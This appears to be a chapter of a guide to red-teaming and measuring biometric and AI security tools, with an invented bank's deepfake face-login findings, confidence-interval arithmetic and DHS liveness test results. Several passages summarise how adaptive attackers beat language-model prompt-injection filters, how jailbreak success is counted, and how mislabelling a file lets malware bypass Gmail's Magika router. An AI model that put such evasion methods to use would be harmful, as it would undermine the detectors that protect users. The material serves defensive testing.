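These labels are too broad for calculating error rates. "Evade AI Model" could describe a printed photo, a screen replay or an injected video. It makes sense to give each attack two labels, a precise one chosen by the owner for counting and a shared one for comparison.

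### An invented record

This example uses the invented bank whose customers log in with their faces, and all the numbers are invented too. Testers attack a separate copy of the system, which runs version 4.2 of the vendor's liveness model with a threshold of 70. They use two models of phone in office lighting. Volunteers also make 300 honest login attempts.

| Submission | Attempts | Accepted | Scores of those accepted |
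| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed photos | 150 | 0 | None |
| Screen replays | 100 | 3 | 71, 72, 74 |
| Injected video | 50 | 10 | 88 to 97 |
| Honest users | 300 | 294 | 70 to 99 |

Altogether 13 of the 300 attacks got through, or 4.3%, a figure that describes none of the three types. (Nor does 0 out of 150 mean that printed photos never work; how often they might still work is a question for statistics.)

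The scores suggest that screen replays and injected videos need different remedies. A threshold of 75 would have stopped all three screen replays, and the bank can count how many real customers it would also have turned away. It wouldn't have stopped any of the injected videos, because they scored as high as real customers.

The software version matters most. The testers sent 40 of the injected videos through version 9 of the bank's app, which looks for fake cameras and blocked all of them before the liveness check scored them. They sent the other 10 through version 8, which the bank still supports for customers with old phones. Version 8 doesn't look for fake cameras, so all 10 reached the liveness check, and all 10 passed it. The overall success rate of 20% therefore combines 0% on version 9 with 100% on version 8.

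The bank's record of this finding looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | Injected face-swap video accepted at login |
| Date and tester | 2 March, internal tester with four years' experience |
| Shared label | ATLAS: Evade AI Model (exercise) |
| Result | 10 of 10 through app version 8; 0 of 40 through version 9 |
| Human reviewer | None, because no attempt led to a video call |
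| Severity | Critical |
| Root causes | Version 8 has no check for fake cameras; the liveness model doesn't recognise this kind of face swap |
| App fix | Refuse logins from version 8. Responsible: head of mobile apps. Deadline: 31 March |
| Model fix | Get a retrained model from the vendor. Responsible: the bank's manager for that contract. Deadline: 30 June |
| Risks of the fixes | 2% of customers can't install version 9; a retrained model may reject more honest users |
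| Retest | App fix: passed on 1 April. Model fix: failed on 6 July |

Even for the vendor's fix, the person responsible works at the bank, because someone has to keep asking the vendor's engineers about it, even though the bank can't manage them.

The app fix is simple to check. On 1 April the testers submit the original 10 videos and 40 new variants through version 8, and the server refuses every login. If the bank had recorded the missing camera check as the only cause, it would now close the finding. An attacker who learned to hide the fake camera from version 9 would then face a liveness check that had accepted all 10 videos.

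To check the model fix, the testers switch off the camera check on the test copy so that the videos reach the model. In March they gave the vendor 6 of the 10 videos to work with and kept 4 back. The vendor delivers model 4.3 at the end of June. It rejects all 6 videos that the vendor had seen, but accepts 1 of the 4 others and 9 of the 40 variants, so the vendor has partly taught its model to recognise six particular files. The testers also repeat the 300 honest login attempts, and rejections rise from 6 to 9. The finding stays open with a new deadline.

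### Keeping the evidence and protecting it

The bank needed the March videos to discover the problem with model 4.3, but each one contains a volunteer's face and a working attack on the bank. The European Commission's definition of sensitive information covers personal data and anything readily usable to attack a firm's systems. If the videos leak, volunteers can't change their faces as they would a password, and criminals can try the videos on the bank and on other customers of the same vendor.

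If the testers delete the fake videos after writing their report, they have to make new ones for the retest. If the new ones don't fool the system, nobody can be sure whether the fix works or the new fakes are less convincing.

Physical fakes can change even when stored carefully. ISO/IEC list age, thickness, moisture and temperature among the properties that can change a fake fingerprint's results, and a silicone mask may also deteriorate. Photographs of the mask are a poor substitute because many biometric systems use additional sensors, and ISO/IEC consider it generally impractical to store and replay all the signals. Testers should keep the mask and the instructions for making it, note its condition, and retest soon.

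Under the Commission's rules, only the control team, the management body, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may have information about a covert test until it ends. Testers must store and dispose of the data they collect securely, but the regulation sets no retention period in years. Test managers can ask for copies of the reports without sensitive information. Producing these copies is much easier if the testers have kept samples and working details in a separate file from the start and refer to them by number in the main report.

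The invented bank could use these rules:

| Record | Who can see it | How long to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack samples and instructions for making them | Testers who do the retests; the vendor gets only the samples it needs for a fix | Until a retest succeeds, and longer if the sample joins the regular test set, but never past the date on the consent form |
| Volunteers' ordinary selfies | Testers who measure error rates | Until the next round of measurements, or the date on the consent form if that is sooner |
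| Scores, versions, thresholds and counts, without names or faces | Testers, the tool's managers, and the vendor for its own product | Through the next two full exercises, about six years |
| Red and blue team reports | Control team, testers and authority; the blue team once the covert phase is over | The same six years |
| Remediation plan | Management body and authority; other staff see the findings they have to fix | The same six years, or until the last finding closes if that is later |

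The bank can usually keep the numbers longer than the samples because the numbers do less harm if they leak, and it needs them to compare exercises. But a leaked list of unfixed weaknesses and their success rates would still help an attacker choose where to start.

The bank has to choose the retention dates before the test, because the volunteers need to know them when they consent. The dates need to allow time for retests as well, since the model fix in the example was still failing four months after the finding. If a volunteer withdraws, the testers should delete that person's samples and note in the record which findings relied on them. They can keep a digital fingerprint of each deleted file, a short code calculated from its contents, to check whether a copy found later is the same file. For the next retest, they can use the same method to make a fake of another volunteer, but they should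 report the result separately from the original series.

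## What test results can prove

In the invented bank's record, the liveness check rejected all 150 printed photos. A check that accepts one printed photo in 200 would also reject all 150 almost half the time. A run with no acceptances can still put an upper limit on how often printed photos are accepted, if the attempts meet some conditions.

### When every attack fails

Assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

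(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reading about operations with no reported complications. Smaller samples need the exact formula.

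| Successful attacks | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 0 of 150 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If all 13 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be one in five. A tester needs 42 attacks without a success to show that the rate is below 7%, the limit in the US identity guidelines, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

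The limit also depends on the level of confidence. The FIDO Alliance uses 80% for some of its biometric tests, which changes the 3 in the rule to about 1.6. Statistical software may print a higher limit than the rule gives, such as 2.4% for 0 of 150. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence.

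If the bank multiplied the 2.0% upper limit by the number of photo attacks it expects next year, it would probably overestimate its losses, because an upper limit isn't a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can cause this kind of error, and recommends combining the test result with what the tester already knew. This Bayesian method starts from a range of plausible rates and updates it with the data.

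With few attempts, though, the starting assumption has a large effect on the estimate. If none of 13 attempts succeeds, two common "neutral" starting points give average estimates of 6.7% and 3.6%. A vendor testing its own product has a reason to prefer the lower one, so it should publish the raw counts alongside its estimate.

If a fake has to pass both the liveness check and a human reviewer, the bank could multiply the two upper limits to get one for the whole route. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining limits this way makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

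### One interval for each attack type

The same reasoning gives a range for attacks that sometimes succeed. These are exact 95% intervals for the bank's record, with the one-sided limit for printed photos:

| Submission | Accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed photos | 0 of 150 | 0% | 0% to 2.0% |
| Screen replays | 3 of 100 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Injected video | 10 of 50 | 20% | 10% to 34% |
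| All attacks | 13 of 300 | 4.3% | 2.3% to 7.3% |

The interval for all attacks lies entirely below the one for injected video. It looks fairly precise because it uses all 300 attempts, but it applies to an attacker who picks methods at random in the same proportions as the testers, whereas a real attacker who knows that injected video works will use it.

If the bank weights each type by how often criminals now use it, the average predicts next month's fraud, at least until the criminals switch methods.

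Even the 20% for injected video is an average over two versions of the bank's app. None of the 40 attempts on version 9 succeeded, which gives an upper limit of 7.2%, while all 10 attempts on version 8 did, which gives a lower limit of 74%. The range of 10% to 34% therefore fits neither version. But splitting the results leaves fewer attempts in each group and widens the intervals, so it makes sense to split only where the defences differ, as they do here.

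The FIDO Alliance's laboratories test remote face checks by making 150 attempts with each of 14 attack types. The Alliance fails a product if more than 10 attempts of any one type succeed, or more than 84 of all 2,100. The laboratory must also report the success rate of the most successful attack type. Because of the overall limit, a product that let through 10 attempts of every type would fail even though it met the limit for each type.

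But these limits apply to the raw counts. A product that lets through 10 of 150 has a measured rate of 6.7%, with a 95% interval of 3.2% to 11.9%. If the true rate for one type were 10%, the product would still have about an 11% chance of passing on it. The Alliance is stricter about rejections of honest users and requires the upper end of an 80% interval to stay below the limit. It expects vendors to aim well below every limit so that they don't fail by bad luck.

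### What repeated attempts do for an attacker

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once. Limits on failed attempts therefore matter as much as the error rate.

NIST's rules for biometric logins allow five failures in a row, or ten if the system has a liveness check that meets its requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before allowing each new attempt. It must switch off biometric login after 50 failures in a row, or 100 with a liveness check.

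| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success at 2% per attempt |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

With a liveness check, the minimum delays add up to only 45 minutes over the last 90 attempts. A patient attacker can wait that long, so most of the protection comes from the final cap on attempts. NIST lets agencies set a lower cap. The FIDO Alliance allows at most five transactions in a remote face check. A product that only just met the Alliance's 7% limit would let an attacker in about 30% of the time over five independent transactions. Laboratories normally switch these caps off during testing, so an owner has to work out their effect afterwards.

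A cap on consecutive failures doesn't limit the total number of attempts. NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once the customer has logged in successfully, which spares honest people from lockouts but resets the count for an attacker too. The cap also applies to one account at a time. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, five attempts on each of 1,000 accounts would open about 96 of them. NIST makes this much harder by allowing biometrics only in combination with a physical device, such as the customer's phone.

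All these figures assume that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. An average success rate of 2% could mean that each attempt has a 2% chance of working on any customer's account, or that 2 customers in 100 have faces the attacker can imitate every time and the rest are safe. After 100 attempts on each account, the attacker would have broken into 87% of accounts in the first case and 2% in the second.

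Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect when trying to get forbidden answers out of chatbots. Under most settings, a single attempt worked about 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of 49 attempts worked varied much more between settings, because some spread the successes over more of the requests. Testers of a face login can check for this by making several attempts against each volunteer and recording each volunteer's results separately.

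### Telling whether a tool has improved

Suppose an attack type succeeded 10% of the time last year and the vendor says its new model has halved the rate. Testers need about 435 attempts in each round of testing to have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level. Larger changes take far fewer attempts to detect.

| Change in the true success rate | Attempts needed per round |
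| --- | --- |
| 50% to 10% | 20 |
| 20% to 10% | 199 |
| 10% to 5% | 435 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,319 |

With 150 attempts per round, testers would detect a fall from 10% to 5% less than 40% of the time. At two minutes each, 435 mask attempts would take one person more than 14 hours, and that covers only one attack type. Many owners won't do that, and they should then report that the test was too small to show a change, not that nothing changed.

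When the bank retested model 4.3, rejections of honest users rose 50%, from 6 in 300 to 9 in 300, but this increase could easily be due to chance. If 15 rejections fell at random between two equal rounds, they would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 6 about 60% of the time.

Testers often need fewer attempts if they run the same samples through both versions. Suppose the old model accepts 20 of 200 stored videos and the new one accepts 10. If each model were tested on a different set of 200 videos, this difference would narrowly miss statistical significance. If both were tested on the same 200, and the new model's 10 were all among the old model's 20, all 10 changed results would be improvements. By chance alone, all 10 would go the same way only about once in 500 times. This method works well for files and stored video, provided the vendor hasn't trained the new model on the test samples,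 but less well for masks, because someone has to hold them up the same way again.

The two rounds also have to count the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one method of attacking a chatbot and 31% for a rival method. The first figure counted a request as a success if at least one of 392 answers was forbidden, while the second was based on one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time. A bank would have the same problem if it counted individual attempts last year and whole login sessions this year.

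Errors in judging success can also make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In an example from the same paper, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and a program that judges the outcomes is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the program makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Such errors matter little for a face login, which either grants access or doesn't, but more for an assistant that explains security alerts, where someone has to decide whether a misleading explanation counts as a successful attack.

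Repeated testing makes a flattering result more likely. Suppose a vendor releases twelve models, and each accepts 2% of fakes of a certain type. If each model is tested in one round of 150 attempts with those fakes, the chance that no fake is accepted in at least one round is about 45%. Quoting only that round would be misleading, so claims of "zero bypasses" should include the number of rounds, attempts and attack types tested.

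### Where the arithmetic stops

Attempts are rarely independent. The FIDO Alliance's 150 attempts per attack type use 15 fakes, each imitating a different volunteer and shown 10 times. If the result depended entirely on the fake, showing it again would add no information, and the test would amount to 15 attempts. If no attack succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would then be 18%, compared with 2.0% for 150 independent attempts. The actual limit is probably between the two, and testers can get closer to 2.0% by making more fakes and showing each one fewer times.

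A larger problem is that testers choose attacks based on the methods they know, the materials they can buy and the tools they already have, rather than sampling at random from everything an attacker might do. An upper limit of 2.0% for printed photos applies to photos like the ones in the test. It gives no information about masks, and not much about photos printed on a different kind of paper.

A low attack success rate in testing may not hold against adaptive attackers, because they look for whatever the tests missed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences for language models, including filters that screen incoming text for hidden instructions. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defences, but attackers who adapted to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original figures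 may have been accurate for the attacks tested. Running more attacks of the same kind would have narrowed the confidence intervals around those figures without moving them closer to 90%.

Testers describe attackers of very different strengths as "adaptive". In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, the adaptive attacker knows how the defence makes its decisions and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, but can't see the model's parameters. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for AI systems that look up documents, calls its attacker "adaptive but minimal" and notes that its results don't establish the worst case.

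The strength of a test result also depends on how many people took part. On some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers in a competition with more than 500 participants collectively succeeded every time. An internal team of five searches far less, so its failure to find an attack is weaker evidence that the system is secure.

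### Estimating a rate or searching for a failure

Software engineers have long distinguished between testing to find faults to fix and testing to estimate reliability. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the first "debug testing" and the second "operational testing", which feeds the software the mix of inputs it will meet in real use. Debug testing may be better at finding faults, but it doesn't provide a defensible estimate of how reliable the software is afterwards.

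Operational testing works well for honest users. A bank can recruit volunteers who resemble its customers, and customers don't try to make the system fail. Testers can't reproduce a stable mix of attacks in the same way, because attackers switch to whatever works. At best, testers can measure how often each type of attack succeeds.

Frankl and colleagues point out that debug testing can waste effort on failures that rarely occur in real use. That objection is weaker for security tools, since an attacker who finds a rare failure can trigger it on purpose as often as the system allows.

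| Exercise | Question it answers | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logins by honest volunteers | How often does the tool reject real customers? | A rate with an interval |
| Many fakes of one type, with the method fixed in advance | How often does this type get through? | A rate with an interval |
| An adaptive attack on a test copy | Can a team with this knowledge and access find a way in? | Whether it did, and the effort it took |
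| A covert attack on the live service | Can attackers reach their goal, and does anyone notice? | The route, the time and the detections |
| A retest after a fix | Do the known attack and its variants still work? | Separate counts for the original and the variants |

A red team's search for a successful attack can produce several success rates, none of which is the system's error rate. Suppose a team tries 400 altered files on a malware detector and only the last one gets through. The team then sends that file 19 more times, and it gets through each time. The success rate is 0.25% for the search, 100% for the successful file and 4.8% for all 419 attempts. The useful finding is that a team of this skill needed 400 attempts to find a file that worked all 20 times it was sent.

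A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. An unsuccessful search can still give some information about the effort a breach takes. In an experiment described in the *Conference Report* of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, students tried to break into a computer system. The times to a breach averaged four hours and appeared to follow an exponential distribution, which results when the chance of a breach is the same in every hour.

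Under that pattern, the rule of three also works for time. If a team searches for T hours without a breach, the 95% lower limit on the average time to a breach is about T/3. A 12-week attack that never reached its goal would give a limit of four weeks for attackers with the same skill and methods. If attackers learn as they go, their chance of a breach isn't constant and may be higher in later weeks than in the first.

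## Laboratory tests of face and liveness checks

Laboratory tests can supply the error rates that a short covert exercise can't. Much of the public evidence on face and liveness checks comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which doesn't sell any of the products it tests.

### How nine products treated honest users

In September 2024, all 634 volunteers in the DHS study of dim light, by Howard and colleagues, took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. They used an app that found the face and took the picture automatically, as a real identity check would. About half also had their pictures taken in a booth, where a staff member corrected their position and asked for another picture if the first was poor. The booth was as bright as an office (600 to 650 lux) for one set of pictures and nearly dark (0 to 20 lux) for the other.

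The nine liveness products were all passive, and each came from a different vendor. Every vendor claimed its product could detect highly sophisticated fakes, and customers were already using eight of the nine. The table shows the share of honest users each product rejected on the phone with the worst result.

| Product | Office light, with staff | Automatic capture | Low light, with staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
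| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Products below the 3% limit | 78% | 44% | 11% |

The vendors had aimed to reject no more than 1% of users. On the worst phone, only six products met that target in office light, three met it with automatic capture, and none met it in low light. Chance could explain a result of 2%, but not the larger misses. If a product really rejected 1% of users on every phone, its worst result among about 300 people would exceed 3% in fewer than 1 in 100 tests.

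A vendor's 1% is therefore a prediction for pictures like those the vendor used to set the threshold. For most of these products, pictures taken in good light with help from a member of staff were apparently similar enough. Product B missed its target by a wide margin even under those conditions, and did slightly better in the dark.

Changing the threshold may not fix such failures. The researchers counted no response from a product as a rejection, and a product that can't find a face in a dark picture may have no score to compare with a threshold.

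Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results. For a typical product that rejects 1.4% of honest users in office light, the model predicts rejection rates of 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor, so an operator that compares several products on one phone misses the differences between phones. The effect of automatic capture is harder to interpret, because those pictures were also taken in warmer light and without a staff member to ask for a second try.

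The study included no attacks, so it can't show whether product G, the only one below 3% throughout, catches fakes well. Howard and colleagues warn that an operator under pressure from rejected customers may loosen the settings, which can let in more fakes even when the light is good.

### Tests with attacks

DHS had tested attacks in an earlier programme, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that it involved 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Of the 21 liveness products, 6 were active and 15 were passive. The target was again to reject 1% of honest users, and Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* gives a limit of 3% for each error rate. If a product didn't respond, DHS counted that as an error for an honest user but not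 for an attack, since an attacker who gets no answer doesn't get in.

Only four of the 21 products met the limit on attacks, according to *IDLive® Face*, a product page from ID R&D, one of the four vendors. ID R&D's passive product accepted no fakes but rejected 8.5% of honest users. It met the limit on rejections on two of the three phones. The only other passive product that stopped every attack missed that limit on all three phones, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

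Another vendor, Paravision, rejected 0.3% of honest users and accepted 3.3% of attacks. It announced a combined error rate of 3.6%, compared with 8.5% for the next best product, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T's liveness detection demo*. Adding the two rates gives equal weight to turning away a customer and letting in an impostor. Paravision's product narrowly missed the limit on attacks and ID R&D's met it, so a bank that worries more about fraud might well rank ID R&D's higher.

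Howard and colleagues point out that the RIVTD attacks took place in good light with staff supervising. Their own study tested honest users in bad conditions. Neither RIVTD nor their study tested fakes in the dark, where an attacker at home could use them.

DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tested the main parts of an identity check separately. Each part had minimum thresholds and stricter goals. Three Biometric Update articles report the results. *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* covers face matching, *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* covers documents, and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers liveness.

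| Part tested | Products | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face matching | 16 | 10 met every threshold, and 5 of them met the goals too |
| Document checks | 7 | 1 met the target for stopping forgeries, and a different one met the goal for accepting genuine documents |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 kept attacks within the limit; 2 did so for rejections of honest users |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 kept attacks within the limit; 8 did so for rejections of honest users |

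Most of the passive products rejected few honest users but accepted many attacks. The exception was Paravision's, which rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users and accepted 1.7% of attacks. It accepted attacks at about half the rate it did in RIVTD, but this shows an improvement only if the fakes in the two programmes were equally good. Among the active products, Idemia Public Security's met every threshold, rejecting 4.8% of honest users and accepting 3.3% of attacks, though it took an average of 23 seconds. Another active product stopped every attack but exceeded the 5% limit on rejections by one percentage point.

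The weakest results were for documents, and a forged licence can defeat a real identity check even when the liveness check and face matcher work correctly. If an attacker puts their own photo on a licence in the victim's name, their live selfie will match it, and they will get the account unless something else catches the forgery.

False match rates also depended heavily on who the impostor was. In RIVTD, 63% of systems rejected random strangers more than 99.99% of the time, but impostors of the same demographic group as the victim were ten times as likely to succeed. In RIVR, false matches for the median system were about 11 times as common between demographically similar people, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. A matcher that accepts one random stranger in 10,000 might therefore accept one in 1,000 if the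 thief picks a victim of similar age, sex and ethnicity, which is easy for someone with many stolen licences.

DHS publishes the results under code names, and vendors can decide whether to reveal theirs, so news coverage leans towards products that did well overall or in some part of the test. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports the vendor Aware's statement that its passive product, P2, blocked all "class C" attacks, one of the classes DHS used. Even if that is true, P2 must have missed the overall limit on attacks, because P9 was the only passive product within it. An operator can ask its vendor for the code name and look up the full results.

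In September 2026, DHS extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The document tests use genuine and counterfeit IDs photographed with smartphones (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*). A good result from the earlier round is weak evidence that a product can recognise a document made with the newest image generators.

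### Gestures against live face swaps

In some liveness checks, the user must turn their head or cover an eye, which is meant to cause visible errors in a deepfake. A video prepared in advance can't follow a random instruction, but live face-swapping software can copy the attacker's movements. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such gestures help.

Six volunteers each recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 attacks, making 108 sessions. In the attacks, one of two publicly available tools replaced the volunteer's face with someone else's, and the researchers injected the result through a fake camera. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then made five to nine random gestures. A deepfake detector that the researchers hadn't trained on either tool scored the video throughout.

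The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated attacks from genuine sessions. The AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 across the gestures.

Part of the gain may come from the extra video rather than the gestures, since the second figure averages several clips and the first relies on a single two-second clip. No single type of gesture gave a clear improvement over holding still. Head movements had some of the best scores, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure they helped, and smiling or raising the eyebrows made little difference.

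Covering part of the face made swaps from one of the tools harder to detect, and the AUC fell from 0.910 to 0.840. The tool was running with an option that leaves objects in front of the face, such as a hand, out of the swap. The researchers didn't repeat the attack with the option off, so they can't be certain it was the cause. Still, a gesture that exposed older face swaps may not expose those from a tool whose makers have since dealt with it, so owners should retest their gestures when the tools change.

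The full system, which also required people to complete every gesture, accepted 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%, 95% interval 0.3% to 9.7%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%, 95% interval 3% to 26%). The real uncertainty is greater than these intervals show because the same six people appear 18 times each.

The researchers had set the thresholds using recordings of one person, who wrote the thesis behind the study. This may partly explain why the system rejected so many genuine sessions. They also excluded sessions that ran out of time and did not record how many there were. If any of those sessions were genuine, the true rejection rate is higher than 11.1%.

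Attackers took longer to complete each gesture, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds depending on the tool, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions. Timing alone gave an AUC of 0.732 per session, which is too low to base a decision on, but it might be useful alongside other evidence. Some of the delay comes from the face-swapping software and the fake camera, so a faster computer might reduce it.

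### What a certificate covers

Vendors often advertise that an independent laboratory has tested their product against a standard, which for presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard does not cover injection attacks or, according to the summary of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2017), the security of the system as a whole. Firc and colleagues applied its two error rates to their injected face swaps, but acknowledge that this goes beyond the standard's scope.

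The European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks, at least until the international standard planned for 2027 appears. An operator therefore needs two sets of results for a remote face check.

Laboratories and vendors also refer to test levels, which generally rise with the difficulty of the attacks, but the numbering isn't consistent. iProov (2025) announced that it had passed the European specification at "Level 4 (High)". FaceTec (2025), a rival, lists its injection result as "L-2", which it calls equivalent to the specification's level "High". The same laboratory, Ingenium, tested both products in 2025. A buyer comparing these numbers could easily conclude that iProov's product had passed a much harder test, so it's better to ask for the laboratory's reports and compare the attacks.

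According to FaceTec's list, the laboratory tried more than 40 types of attack, including emulated phones and phones with their restrictions removed, and the product detected all of them. The entry lists one version of the Android software as the product tested, so a bank whose customers use iPhones or a later version would have to ask whether the result still applies.

The final US guidelines for identity proofing, NIST SP 800-63A-4, require services to use tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3 to show that they meet the 7% limit on impostors' fakes. In its comments to NIST, FaceTec quoted the 15% limit recommended in a draft of the companion volume on logins and asked for a limit of zero instead. No laboratory could confirm a rate of zero, and a product would be more likely to meet that limit in a small test than in a large one.

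NIST's 7% limit covers the liveness check and the face match together, while the 3% limit in DHS's RIVTD covers the liveness check alone, so the two aren't comparable. A liveness check that accepts 10% of fakes would fail the DHS test, but the service could still meet NIST's limit if the face matcher rejected four in ten of those, leaving 6%.

Temoshok and colleagues add requirements that a certificate alone may not meet. Services must test their biometric tools in conditions much like actual use, including on the devices their customers are likely to have. They must also publish at least a summary of the results. No demographic group may have an error rate more than 25% higher than that of the population as a whole. If the face matcher fails to recognise 0.6% of all users, for example, it may fail for at most 0.75% of any one group. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes tens of thousands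 of comparisons per group, far more than most owners could collect from volunteers.

### Why the samples are secret

Researchers have published collections of pictures of real and fake faces since at least 2010, and anyone can use them to test a liveness check cheaply. But vendors can train their products on the same pictures, and a product that has been trained on them does better in the test than it would on faces it has never seen. Howard and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test of commercial products needs either new pictures or a collection that developers have never had access to.

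The laboratory can also keep the types of attack secret. According to ID R&D, NIST told vendors about some of the attacks in its 2023 evaluation of liveness software and withheld others so that vendors couldn't tune their products to them. Secret pictures of a familiar type of mask can reveal that a product has memorised particular examples, but a secret type of mask is a harder test because the product has to detect an attack its makers may not have thought of.

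It is hard for an operator to keep its test fakes secret. If the liveness check runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every fake the testers submit and could train on them before the next round. The contract can forbid this, but the operator would struggle to check whether the vendor complied. It is safer to hold back some fakes for each future round, as the invented bank did with four of its videos, and treat the rest as known.

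The other strength of the DHS tests is that products face the same conditions. The laboratory can run identical pictures through all the passive products, so differences in their results can't be due to different volunteers or lighting. Active products need people to respond live, so their tests can't be repeated exactly.

But even a careful laboratory test covers only one version of one component. The volunteers in the low-light study were photographed in 2024, and vendors may well have replaced the tested versions by the time the results came out in 2026. The tests also leave out the operator's helpdesk, its limit on failed attempts and its fraud team. Operators can use the error rates to choose between products and decide what to test in-house, but a bank can't use them to predict how many fraudulent accounts it will open.

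### Methods an internal team can copy

Much of the laboratories' method needs care more than money. An internal team can adopt these parts of it:

| Method | How to use it |
| --- | --- |
| Measured lighting | Use a light meter and test in both bright and near-dark rooms, with fakes as well as honest users |
| The same volunteers on every phone | Compare each person's results across phones, and report the worst phone separately |
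| Automatic capture | Let volunteers use the real app alone, with nobody to correct them |
| Missing responses | Count them separately for honest users and for fakes |
| Similar impostors | Pair volunteers of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity when testing the face matcher |
| A still baseline | Record a few seconds of holding still before each gesture test, and compare clips of equal length |
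| Withheld fakes | Keep some samples and at least one type of attack from the vendor until the test |

A small test is enough to find the worst problems. In low light on an iPhone 14, product C would reject about 13 out of 20 honest volunteers, which a team could discover in an afternoon by testing in a dark meeting room. Showing that a product is good takes more people. To be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than 3% of honest users on a given phone in given lighting, the team would need to test 99 volunteers and see no rejections.

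## Insider attacks on detectors in use, and the fixes that followed

An internal team can attack a tool that customers depend on, give the results to the engineers and then attack the repaired version, whereas a laboratory can measure how often a product fails but can't repair it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* is an unusually complete public account of such work. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind attacked Gmail's malware scanning with the Gmail team's permission, tried six ways of fixing the weakness they found, and helped to deploy one of them. Seven of the paper's ten authors had also written the paper that introduced Magika, the AI model they attacked.

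### How Gmail sorts attachments

Running the most advanced detectors on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail splits the work into three stages. A fast scan looks for known signs of malware. If it finds none, one or more routing programs identify the file's type. A scanner specialised for that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs, then looks for more sophisticated malware.

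Magika, one of the routers, is a neural network that reads 512 bytes from each of the start, middle and end of a file and estimates which of 113 types the file is. Google reported that it identified file types 12% better than the earlier rule-based tools, and that this improvement let specialised AI scanners check 11% more files.

The weakness arises because Magika's label determines which scanner checks a file. If Magika labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner for Windows programs, and even a good PDF scanner can't catch it because it never receives the file.

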